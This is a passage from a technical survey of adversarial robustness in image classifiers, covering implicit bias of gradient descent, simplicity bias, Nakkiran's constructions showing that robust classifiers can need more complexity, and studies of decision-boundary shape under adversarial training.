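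More detailed labels can change what gradient descent learns. Li and colleagues proved that if the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, the neurons learn individual cluster centres, and the resulting two-class classifier's robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible. In experiments, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Networks trained on the ten original labels were better at telling the groups apart under attack than networks trained on only the two group labels. The same was true for odd and even digits in MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 network in the last section was also trained on ten labels and failed on every attacked image, so this much detail is far from enough on photographs.

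### When the same bias helps

Min and Vidal found that changing the neurons can make gradient descent favour the robust solution. They raised each ReLU neuron's output to a power p and divided the result by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the neuron's vector of incoming weights. With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron.

The power matters early in training, when the weights are still small and mostly change direction. A neuron that contributes to the red output turns towards a weighted sum of the red centres that activate it, where each centre's factor is proportional to cos^(p−1) of its angle to the neuron. Suppose a neuron points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), between two red centres on the coordinate axes. With p = 1, the factors are equal, so the neuron turns towards the centres' average. With p = 2, the factors are 0.8 and 0.6, so the neuron's direction does not change. With p = 3, they are 0.64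 and 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the first centre, which increases that centre's share of the sum further.

For K tight clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, Min and Vidal proved that the averaging classifier fails under perturbations slightly larger than 1/√K. A classifier with p of at least 2 and neurons aligned with the individual centres withstands perturbations of almost 0.71. They conjectured that gradient flow finds these two classifiers, reaching the robust one when p is at least 3 but not too large. The conjecture assumes small initial weights, tight clusters, plenty of data, a wide network and long training. Their proofs about training covered only the early phase, on a dataset consisting of the cluster centres.

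Experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using Adam and ordinary initial weights. Higher powers made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on unperturbed images. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the cluster theory does not fully explain the improvement.

These results suggest that gradient descent does not always produce small margins. In the cluster model, the size of the margin depends on the neurons and the labels as well as the training algorithm. But all the theorems cover only two-layer networks, and real images do not form a few perpendicular clusters.

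### Convergence can take too long

Even when the implicit bias leads toward the best boundary, training may stop long before reaching it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies one of the simplest cases, a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1.

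They proved that gradient descent approaches this boundary, but that for almost all initial weights the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, and whose denominator grows with the weights, which increase only logarithmically. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 from the middle after 10,000 steps, it will be about 0.05 away after 100 million.

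Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but they have not ruled it out. Slow convergence cannot be the whole explanation. In the example just given, the network already has 90% of the available margin after 10,000 steps, a far larger share than the CIFAR-10 network has. Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate during training and continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, but their networks were still fragile.

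### Preferring the simplest feature

In the cluster model, a standard network combines all the useful directions into one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets on which networks ignore most of the useful directions. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Their simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four.

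One dataset has d = 50 coordinates, of which one is a linear feature and 49 are five-slab features. Any one of them is enough to predict the label perfectly. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d coordinates would have an l2 margin of order √d, because an attacker would have to change a large share of them. The margin would not grow with d if the classifier used only the linear coordinate.

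Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network uses by replacing some of them in each test example with values from random other examples. This keeps the overall distribution of those coordinates but removes their connection to the label. They measured how well the network's outputs separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, while randomising all the slab coordinates left it at 1, even when there were 249 of them.

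The networks could learn slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates, with seven slabs, allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate and got about 95% of test examples right.

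They found the same behaviour with images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network and a dataset with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a constant number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab coordinate, which have barely changed. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct output reaches 1. The linear coordinate alone brings the output close to that level, so almost no gradient remains to learn the slabs from.

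As expected, small changes to the linear coordinate fooled the networks trained on the 50-coordinate data. Shah and colleagues also computed perturbations to fool the networks on many inputs at once, and 99.6% of the permitted change went to that coordinate.

The bias persisted under adversarial training. The networks increased their margin somewhat by combining several simple features where the data contained them, but they still ignored every complex feature and were less robust than they could have been on this data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks did not make them use the complex features either. These tests used fully connected networks on artificial data, so they do not rule out that adversarial training finds more complex features in photographs. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*,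 also found that implicit bias still matters in adversarial training and can come from the optimiser or the network's architecture.

The optimiser also affects how simple the boundary is under standard training. Vasudeva and colleagues adapted the slab data into a problem with one cluster for the first class and two for the second. In one experiment, the centres are at (−0.375, 0) and (0.225, ±0.3). Gradient descent learns the straight boundary x₁ = 0, which is 0.225 from the nearest centres. The best vertical line would be 0.30 away, and a boundary with one bend can be 0.335 away from all three. Their analysis of a simplified form of Adam without momentum gives the bent boundary x₁ = −|x₂|/3, which is 0.31 from the nearest centres.

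On MNIST digits with a coloured patch that usually matched the label, Adam also produced a more curved boundary and larger margins overall. But Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so switching to Adam seems to weaken the bias on some data without eliminating it.

Frei and colleagues report a proof by Safran, Vardi and Lee that two-layer ReLU networks with a single input are biased towards functions with few linear regions, the intervals on which the function is a straight line. Safran and colleagues used this result to show that such networks generalise well, so the bias that may reduce robustness can also improve accuracy on new examples.

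### Explanations based on the data

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the cause lies in the data. As *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises their argument, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People often cannot see or interpret these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy. On this view, adversarial examples arise because a network correctly uses a real but fragile pattern.

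This is compatible with implicit bias, as the four clusters show. Along the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), every red centre has a positive component and every blue centre has an equally large negative one. That component predicts the label perfectly, but a perturbation of size 0.5 erases it, so it is a predictive but fragile feature. Such features explain why a network can be both accurate and fragile, but not why training ignored equally predictive robust features in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The training method or the architecture has to explain that.

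Another explanation is that in high-dimensional space, even rare errors can be close to most inputs. Suppose the coordinates of an input are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within l2 distance 2.33 of an error. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions, so it is small compared with the length of a typical input with 3,072 coordinates, which is about 55. With an error rate of 6.2%, the test error of the CIFAR-10 network in the last section, the distance is 1.54. For half the inputs to be more than 5 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about three in ten million.

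If images behaved like this, small margins would follow from ordinary test error, and no training method could enlarge them much without making the classifier far more accurate. But how strong this conclusion is depends on how the data are spread out. Min and Vidal cite proofs that some distributions allow no robust classifier at all, and a result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space.

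In the cluster model, as the clusters shrink to single points, the averaging network's natural error falls to zero and the inequality no longer implies that any error is nearby, but the network's margin stays far below the available one. The CIFAR-10 network also left most of the available margin unused on training images that it classified without error.

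## Can a task force robust classifiers to be more complex?

Standard training tends to find simple boundaries even when the same network could represent a more robust one, and a better training method might find the robust one. But in some tasks every simple classifier is fragile, so no method that searches only among simple classifiers can find a robust one.

Nakkiran listed three possible reasons why people can train accurate classifiers but not equally accurate robust ones. A robust classifier may take more data to learn, take more computation to learn, or have to be more complex. In the third case, even unlimited data and computation won't help if training searches only classifiers that are too simple, because none of them is robust. Nakkiran constructed two tasks for which he could prove that a robust classifier has to be more complex.

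### Adding up weak evidence

In Construction 1, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has n coordinates, and each one independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear and return the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

A single coordinate predicts the label barely better than a guess, but many coordinates together are reliable. On average, each one contributes 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 in the direction of the right label. With n = 40,000, the sum of all coordinates averages 800 in that direction, with a standard deviation of about 200. Its sign is wrong only when the sum falls at least four standard deviations below the mean, which happens about once in 30,000 examples.

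An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.5 towards the wrong label shifts the sum by 20,000, which is 25 times its mean. A shift of just over 0.02 per coordinate is enough to make the classifier mislabel a typical example. Random noise of the same size as the attack does little harm. Adding uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every coordinate raises the standard deviation from 200 to 208, and the classifier still mislabels only about one in 16,000 examples.

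Rounding each coordinate to −1 or 1, whichever is closer, before adding fixes this. A coordinate of 1 is still at least 0.5 after the attack, so rounding restores it. The adversarial error then equals the natural error, about one in 30,000, for any radius below 1.

Whether the rounding classifier is much more complex depends on the measure. It needs little extra computation, because a network can round each coordinate with two ReLU neurons. For a coordinate t, ReLU(2t + 1) − ReLU(2t − 1) − 1 equals 1 when t is at least 0.5 and −1 when t is at most −0.5. Geometrically, the rounding classifier is far more complex, since the plain sum has one flat boundary, whereas the rounded sum's boundary has six flat pieces for three coordinates and about 3.9 million for 21. The VC dimension does not rise, because every classifier in the new class rounds its input in the same way.

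Nakkiran's proofs give a coordinate's mean contribution as 0.01 instead of 0.02, so his theorems require a radius above 0.02, not 0.01 as printed. At a radius of 0.015, the plain sum of the coordinates becomes robust if there are enough of them. With a million coordinates, the sum has a mean of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, and the attacker can shift it by only 15,000.

### A trade-off that belongs to the class

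Construction 1 also offers an explanation for the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose every weight is 0 or 1, so that a classifier picks k coordinates and adds them. At radius 0.5, the errors are:

| Coordinates added | Natural error | Adversarial error | Adversarial error with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 9 | 47.5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| 101 | 42% | over 99.99% | 42% |
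| 40,000 | 0.003% | almost 100% | 0.003% |

A classifier that reads one coordinate is as robust as it is accurate, but it is nearly useless. Adding more coordinates makes it more accurate and also gives the attacker more coordinates to change. Nakkiran proved that every classifier of this kind satisfies

R_adv(h) + R(h)^γ ≥ 1

where γ depends on the radius but not on n. The proof uses two bounds that depend exponentially on k. The natural error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates point to the wrong label. The probability of surviving the attack is at most e^(−δ²k/2), where δ is the radius minus the mean contribution, or 0.48 here. Both bounds shrink by a constant factor with each added coordinate, so a fixed power of the natural error is always at least as large as the probability of surviving.

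With the corrected mean, γ is about 0.16 at radius 0.5, so a classifier with 1% natural error must have an adversarial error of at least 52%. This bound is loose because a classifier needs about 13,500 coordinates to reach 1% natural error, and with that many the attack almost always succeeds.

The rounding classifier violates the inequality, with both errors near 0.003%. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the restriction to sums, not from the task. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proved only that the adversarial error cannot fall below some constant. At radius 0.5, his argument gives a lower bound of about 11%, and Markov's inequality raises it to 32%. If the absolute weights add up to W, the sum is never below −W and averages at most 0.02W. It must exceed 0.5W to withstand the attack, which happens with probability at most 1.02/1.5, or 68%.

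At the opposite extreme, a learner may choose any region of space as one class. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the region that minimises adversarial error at radius ε with the region that minimises natural error. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two regions is at most a constant times √ε if the ideal boundary has corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. This distance therefore vanishes as ε approaches zero.

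Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to Nakkiran's inequality. They describe the inequality as covering linear classifiers, but Nakkiran proved it only for weights of 0 and 1. The result of Morris and colleagues measures how far the boundary moves, not the increase in errors, and it assumes smoothly varying data, which excludes Construction 1. It also does not show that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when the classes follow Gaussian distributions, a trade-off can remain regardless of the hypothesis class, training method or amount of data.

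### A clue that an attacker can erase

Construction 2 shows that robustness can require more than a small addition like the rounding in Construction 1. The input is a string z of n random bits, preceded by one extra coordinate. The label is g(z) for some fixed function g, and the extra coordinate is 0 when the label is 0 and ε when it is 1. Reading that coordinate gives the label without error.

With ε = 0.1, the string 1011 and the label 1, the input is (0.1, 1, 0, 1, 1). An attacker can set the extra coordinate to 0.05 for both classes, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Rounding still recovers the bits of z after any change smaller than 0.5. (The paper allows ε up to 1 here, but beyond 0.5 the attacker could erase z too.) A robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to compute g.

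Nakkiran takes g to be hard on average, meaning that no algorithm within a given limit does noticeably better than guessing on random inputs. A function that labels each n-bit string by coin flip is almost always hard in this sense. For n = 30, describing it takes a table of 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes. There are far fewer one-megabyte programs than such tables, so almost no table has a program that short. A similar count shows that for almost every table, no short program does much better than guessing. A classifier could store the whole table, but the table doubles in size with each bit added to the input.

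A weakness of this version is that the clue is in a single odd coordinate, unlike anything in an image. Nakkiran's formal version spreads the clue over n pairs of numbers. The two numbers in a pair are equal when the label is 0 and differ by 2ε, wrapping around at 1, when the label is 1. The attacker closes the gap by moving each number by ε. Further pairs encode the bits of z as differences of 0 or 0.5, which survive attacks of any radius below 1/8. Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and random noise no longer hides the clue, because a classifier can check many pairs.

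### Robust classifiers that are easy to use but hard to find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) used the erasable clue before Nakkiran's paper did, to argue that computation is the obstacle to robustness. In its task, the robust classifier takes little compute to run, but a learner cannot find it efficiently.

Each input looks like Gaussian noise in d dimensions except along a few hidden directions. Along those directions, the two classes concentrate on different values, chosen so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the directions can classify the inputs robustly. A learner has to find them among exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates, and statistics taken along a wrong candidate provide almost no information. An additional coordinate encodes the label, so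 a simple linear classifier succeeds until an attacker erases that coordinate.

Bubeck and colleagues proved this hardness for statistical-query algorithms, which query approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent is one of these algorithms, because a gradient is an average. They need exponentially many queries, even though a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information for the task. The theorem does not cover methods such as nearest neighbours, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too.

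*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces this restriction with a cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. The key is the factorisation of a large number, and a classifier that contains it can separate the classes.

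Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in the claim that this classifier is both efficient and very robust. The classifier undoes an attack by trying every possible set of altered bits. For a 1,000-bit input, there are about 166 million possible sets if three bits are altered and about 2.6 × 10²³ if ten are. Whether a faster method exists is an open question in number theory.

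Their own construction avoids the problem with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some of the bits change. An input contains one bit that reveals the label, followed by the coded form of a random string x and a check bit. The check bit is g(x) for one class and its opposite for the other. Once the attacker erases the first bit, a classifier has to decode the rest, compute g(x) and compare it with the check bit.

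The choice of g determines which of Nakkiran's hypotheses applies. If g is a random function, no efficient robust classifier exists, as in Construction 2. If g is a pseudorandom function, anyone with its secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell it from a random one. In that case, a short, fast classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that does noticeably better than chance. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

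Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that a one-way function can be built from any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but a single attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to chance. When that attacker perturbs examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the two resulting distributions apart, but no efficient algorithm can learn to do so, which is enough to build the function. The researchers would be very surprised if photographs could be used to build cryptography, so they suspect that a robust classifier for a natural task, if one exists, can be found efficiently. The converse does not cover milder difficulties, such as a task on which efficient learners reach 70% accuracy under attack when 95% is possible.

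Simpler functions can also be hard to learn robustly. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) finds that efficient robust learning can be impossible even for monotone conjunctions, which return "yes" when every attribute on a list is present. Its conclusion suggests that correctness on an entire ball around each input may be too strict a requirement.

### Do images resemble these tasks?

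Nakkiran claims only that such tasks exist, which his theorems prove. In Construction 1, "simple" means linear, and a two-layer ReLU network can already do the rounding. If such a network were fragile on this task, the cause would have to be training rather than a lack of capacity, as in the cluster examples, where networks averaged the evidence instead of using thresholds. Construction 2 is hard even for large networks, but it uses a function that Nakkiran says is unlikely to appear in nature. He suggests that a function hard only for networks of a certain size would be more realistic. Nobody has shown that recognising objects is such a function.

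The erasable clue is easier to find in images. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image that matched its class and changed every pixel by 8/255. A network with standard training classified these images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the originals. When the images were given patterns for the wrong classes, its accuracy was close to zero. It had learned the patterns instead of the pictures, although other networks learn to classify the original images well.

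Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for naturally occurring clues. They sorted the 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10's pixel space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 directions hold 0.02% of the variance, which is too little to classify even the training images robustly, but they still allowed 39% accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variation hold 72% of the variance but allowed only 43% accuracy.

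CIFAR-10 matches one half of Construction 2, since it contains faint features that predict the class but that a small perturbation can erase. The other half requires that predicting the class without those features be inherently complex, and the evidence for that is weaker. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex image models tend to be more robust to most of the attacks it tested, but in some cases they were less robust to one attack, Pixle. Prach and Lampert trained networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on test images. They concluded that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but warned that far more training data would probably require larger networks.

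Prach and Lampert blame the amount of data, and support this with a task built on the same template as Construction 2. With 50,000 examples and 23 coordinates, a learner sees at most 1.2% of the possible strings and has to guess the labels of the rest once the clue is gone. This is consistent with *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), which proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor, because that theorem compares the two kinds of learning for the same hypothesis class. In Prach and Lampert's task, ordinary learning succeeds with a tiny class of classifiers that read only the clue, whereas robust learning needs a class that contains every possible labelling of the strings. The task needs more data because it needs this richer class, so it cannot separate Nakkiran's data hypothesis from his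 complexity hypothesis.

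## What changes when the same network is trained for robustness?

In some of the tasks in the last section, a robust classifier needed a richer hypothesis class than an accurate one. When one architecture is given both standard and adversarial training, the hypothesis class stays the same. It contains every classifier that some setting of the weights produces, so neither the class nor its VC dimension depends on the training loss. If adversarial training leads to a more intricate boundary, the resulting classifier is a different member of the same class, and standard training could in principle have found it.

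### When a flat boundary is not enough

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) derives a radius beyond which a robust boundary has to bend. The method uses only the training data, so it applies to any network. It takes a training example x with d coordinates and finds its d nearest neighbours in another class. That makes d + 1 points, which is the VC dimension of flat boundaries (hyperplanes) in d dimensions. Unless the points happen to lie in a single hyperplane, a flat boundary can separate x from the neighbours.

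The next step is to find the point closest to x in the neighbours' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. If x moved to that point, no flat boundary could separate it from the neighbours, because a flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side has their weighted averages on that side too. Kienitz and colleagues measure the distance from x to this point for every training example x and call the smallest distance R*.

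In the four-point example, the blue point D has the red neighbours A and B, whose hull is the segment between them. D is 1.67 from this segment, and the other three points are farther from their neighbours' hulls, so R* is 1.67. The best straight line has a margin of only 0.84, half of R*. This is less than the available margin of 1.03, half the class separation, even though R* is well above 1.03. The definition of R* lets only one example move. If the neighbours need the same margin, the line has to split the distance between the two sides, so a flat boundary fails beyond R*/2.

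The table gives Kienitz and colleagues' l2 measurements, with R*/2 added.

| Dataset | Half the class separation | R* | R*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 0.128 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 0.289 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0.453 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0.827 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, R* is below half the class separation, and Kienitz and colleagues conclude that a classifier using all the available room needs a locally more complex boundary. They draw no conclusion for the other two datasets, where R* is larger. But R*/2 is below half the separation in all four datasets, so each has at least one group of images that needs a bent boundary to get the margin the nearest-neighbour classifier guarantees. The SVHN row is uncertain because a later table in the same paper gives 0.525 for R* and 1.003 for half the separation.

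A common l2 radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is below R* but above R*/2. The decision boundary must therefore bend somewhere for every training image to be robust, but the result guarantees a bend only at the tightest place in the dataset. The groups of neighbours are also not very local, because with one neighbour per coordinate, each group contains 3,072 of the 5,000 training images in the other class.

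### Thirteen robust networks and 132 blurred images

Kienitz and colleagues then tested whether real robust networks have these extra bends. For CIFAR-10, they found 132 hull points that lie less than half the class separation from a training image. If a network gives a hull point the label of the nearby training image and labels the neighbours correctly, its boundary must bend between them. They took thirteen published robust networks, reset the weights, and retrained them on unperturbed images with Adam.

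Kienitz and colleagues report four pairs of networks in their main table. In these pairs, the robust networks assigned the training image's label to 79% to 94% of the hull points, while the retrained networks assigned it to 50% to 62%. All thirteen pairs showed the same pattern. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Every training image has one hull point for each of the nine other classes, so the 132 are about 0.03% of the total. Most are strongly blurred, with no recognisable object, because they are averages of many photographs. No label is clearly right for them, and Kienitz and colleagues argue that training a network to keep the original label at such distances amounts to adding label noise. Test accuracy fell when they added 26,608 hull points to the training set with the original images' labels, and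 rose slightly when they used the neighbours' labels instead.

The inference also requires the network to classify every neighbour in the average correctly, and robust networks often misclassify training images. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, training accuracy was 99.98% after standard training and 86% after adversarial training at l2 radius 1. If some neighbours are on the wrong side of the boundary, the hull point can keep the original label even when the boundary is flat.

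Even where the extra bends are real, they may not make the whole boundary more complex, since adversarial training could remove bends elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues assume that local complexity adds up to global complexity, on the grounds that networks tend to build connected regions for each class. By their test, the boundaries of the retrained networks also bend at at least half of the points. The two versions of a network may also differ in more than the loss, because one of the robust networks comes from work on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

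### Flatter near the data

Curvature measurements seem to contradict the idea that robust boundaries are more complex. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. In plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundary moved away from the images and became flatter.

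The curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the input moves, also fell sharply when averaged over 100 test images. As a result, simple attacks became almost as effective as elaborate ones. At l-infinity radius 4/255, the original network kept 38% accuracy against an attack with a single gradient step but only 0.2% against one with 20 steps. After the extra training, these figures were 61% and 57%. When the loss is almost linear around an image, the first gradient already points in nearly the best direction, so further steps add little.

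To explain why lower curvature helps, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the length of the gradient, c the increase in loss needed to change the label, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest successful l2 perturbation r then satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

The two sides are equal if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In that case, with g = c = 1, the attacker has to move a distance of about 1 when the curvature ν is close to 0. The distance falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.25 at ν = 24. With more curvature, the loss gets steeper more quickly as the attacker moves, so it reaches the threshold sooner.

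This calculation holds the gradient and the starting loss fixed, but training changes both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tested curvature more directly, by adding a penalty to the loss for changes in the gradient between an image and a nearby point. Their method, CURE, does not train on adversarial examples, but at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with a published 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network trained with CURE, an attack that does not use gradients was no more successful than one that does, so the method had probably not just hidden the gradients from the attacker. Reducing curvature therefore seems to produce much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

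The activation function can also reduce curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on training images without a matching gain on test images.

### Flat pieces, and more of them

A decision boundary can have low curvature near the data and still be intricate overall. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) gives an experimental example. Each input has 100 coordinates. Up to a rotation, the first is +ε for one class and −ε for the other. The second takes one of twelve values, spaced 10 apart, that alternate between the classes, like the slabs in Shah and colleagues' data. The remaining coordinates are noise.

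A network can separate the classes with one flat boundary across the first coordinate, which gives a margin of at most ε, or with eleven parallel boundaries across the second, which give a margin of up to 5. When ε was below 0.2, standard training produced the eleven boundaries and the network almost ignored the first coordinate. Once ε exceeded 0.5, training switched abruptly to the single boundary, although this gave up most of the available margin. The network classified all test examples correctly in both cases. Moving the training examples slightly was enough to change which function training selected from the hypothesis class.

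The eleven-piece boundary is flat near every example, like the single-piece boundary. If the single-piece boundary had small ripples, replacing it with the eleven flat pieces would lower the curvature near the data while increasing the number of pieces. Adversarial training at a radius above ε would make the first coordinate useless and leave only the alternating one, although in Shah and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks still did not use the slabs.

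On photographs, adversarial training also seems to remove parts of the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins separately for different spatial frequencies, from low ones, which describe broad areas of light and dark, to high ones, which describe fine detail. Networks given standard training on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the margins largely swapped too, so the pattern came mainly from the data rather than the architecture.

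On CIFAR-10, the standard network had small margins at all frequencies. It evidently relied on fine detail, because its accuracy fell to 27% on images without the high frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on these filtered images, it lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original images, and its margins at high frequencies became very large.

Adversarial training had a similar effect. It increased margins at all frequencies, but most at the high ones, even though its perturbations were concentrated in the low ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that slightly moving the training images hides some features from the network, so it no longer has a boundary in those directions and is simpler in that respect.

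They also found that changing a few training images can reshape the boundary near them. When they replaced 100 of CIFAR-10's training images with adversarial versions and continued training, the margins around those images grew greatly in the direction of the original perturbation. The boundary around 1,000 unmodified images changed much less, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

Adversarial training also simplifies the boundary by leaving some unusual or mislabelled examples unfitted. To fit a mislabelled digit surrounded by correctly labelled ones, a network has to assign a small region around it to the wrong class. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST. Standard training fitted every label, but adversarial training at l-infinity radius 0.3 left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. It still fitted most of the wrong labels, of which there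 must have been around 8,000. In a two-dimensional problem with circles of different sizes, adversarial training gave the large circles more margin and ignored some of the small ones, whereas standard training fitted them all with very little margin.

Training can change the size of the decision boundary differently in different regions, so measuring its total size is not enough. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the boundary's size by drawing random points and counting how many are very close to it. It samples around the training images and, separately, around boundary points that lie between images of different classes. The experiments vary dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and do not include adversarial training. In convolutional networks, more dropout at first reduced the amount of boundary near the training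 images while generally increasing it between the classes. Adversarial training could plausibly have the same effect, but testing this would require a separate measurement.

### More labels or fewer?

Li and colleagues' cluster theory predicts that more detailed labels make standard training more robust, because the network can no longer average all the clusters in a class. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem in which each class consists of several discs. They gave every disc its own label, trained a network in the standard way, then merged the labels. Its boundary had more bends and larger margins than that of a network trained on two labels, though adversarial training produced the most intricate boundary and the largest margins.

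The same test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, compared two networks. One learned the 100 labels, and its outputs were added up within each group. The other learned only the 20 groups. The first had a lower adversarial error at every radius tested, even though both networks ended up sorting images into the same 20 groups.

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found the opposite under adversarial training. They picked one CIFAR-10 class as the target and trained networks to distinguish it from the other nine, which were grouped under anywhere from one shared label to nine separate ones, for a total of two to ten labels. To compare the networks fairly, they counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class. Over 20 random orderings of the classes, more labels made the networks less robust,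 with most of the difference between two and six labels.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different training methods. Qian and colleagues also trained networks in the standard way, but reported those networks' accuracy on unperturbed images, which rose slightly with more labels. They did not measure whether more labels reduced adversarial error in those networks, as Sanyal and colleagues found.

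A likely explanation is that extra labels can both help and hurt. Under standard training, they push the network to learn features that it would otherwise merge or ignore. Adversarial training already penalises fragile features, so it may gain less from the extra information. It also has to keep every pair of labelled classes apart under attack. If cats and aeroplanes have separate labels, the boundary between them must be robust, even if the network is tested only on whether an image shows a dog.

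Qian and colleagues used their finding to build a ten-class classifier from ten adversarially trained networks, each of which recognises one class. With ResNet-18, it kept 63.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 61.5% for a single network. The gain was larger for a small convolutional network, from 47.4% to 55.4%. But ten networks form a different and larger hypothesis class than one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of simpler tasks. A "simpler" task here is one with fewer classes, not necessarily one with a simpler boundary.

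### Training on the margin itself

Adversarial training normally uses the same radius for every image, although some images are much farther from the decision boundary than others. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) choose the radius separately for each image. They search for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, which ends at the decision boundary, and reduce the loss at that point. This increases the margin, the distance from the image to the boundary, so the next step uses a larger perturbation. They also show that adversarial training with a fixed radius maximises only a lower or an upper bound on the margin.

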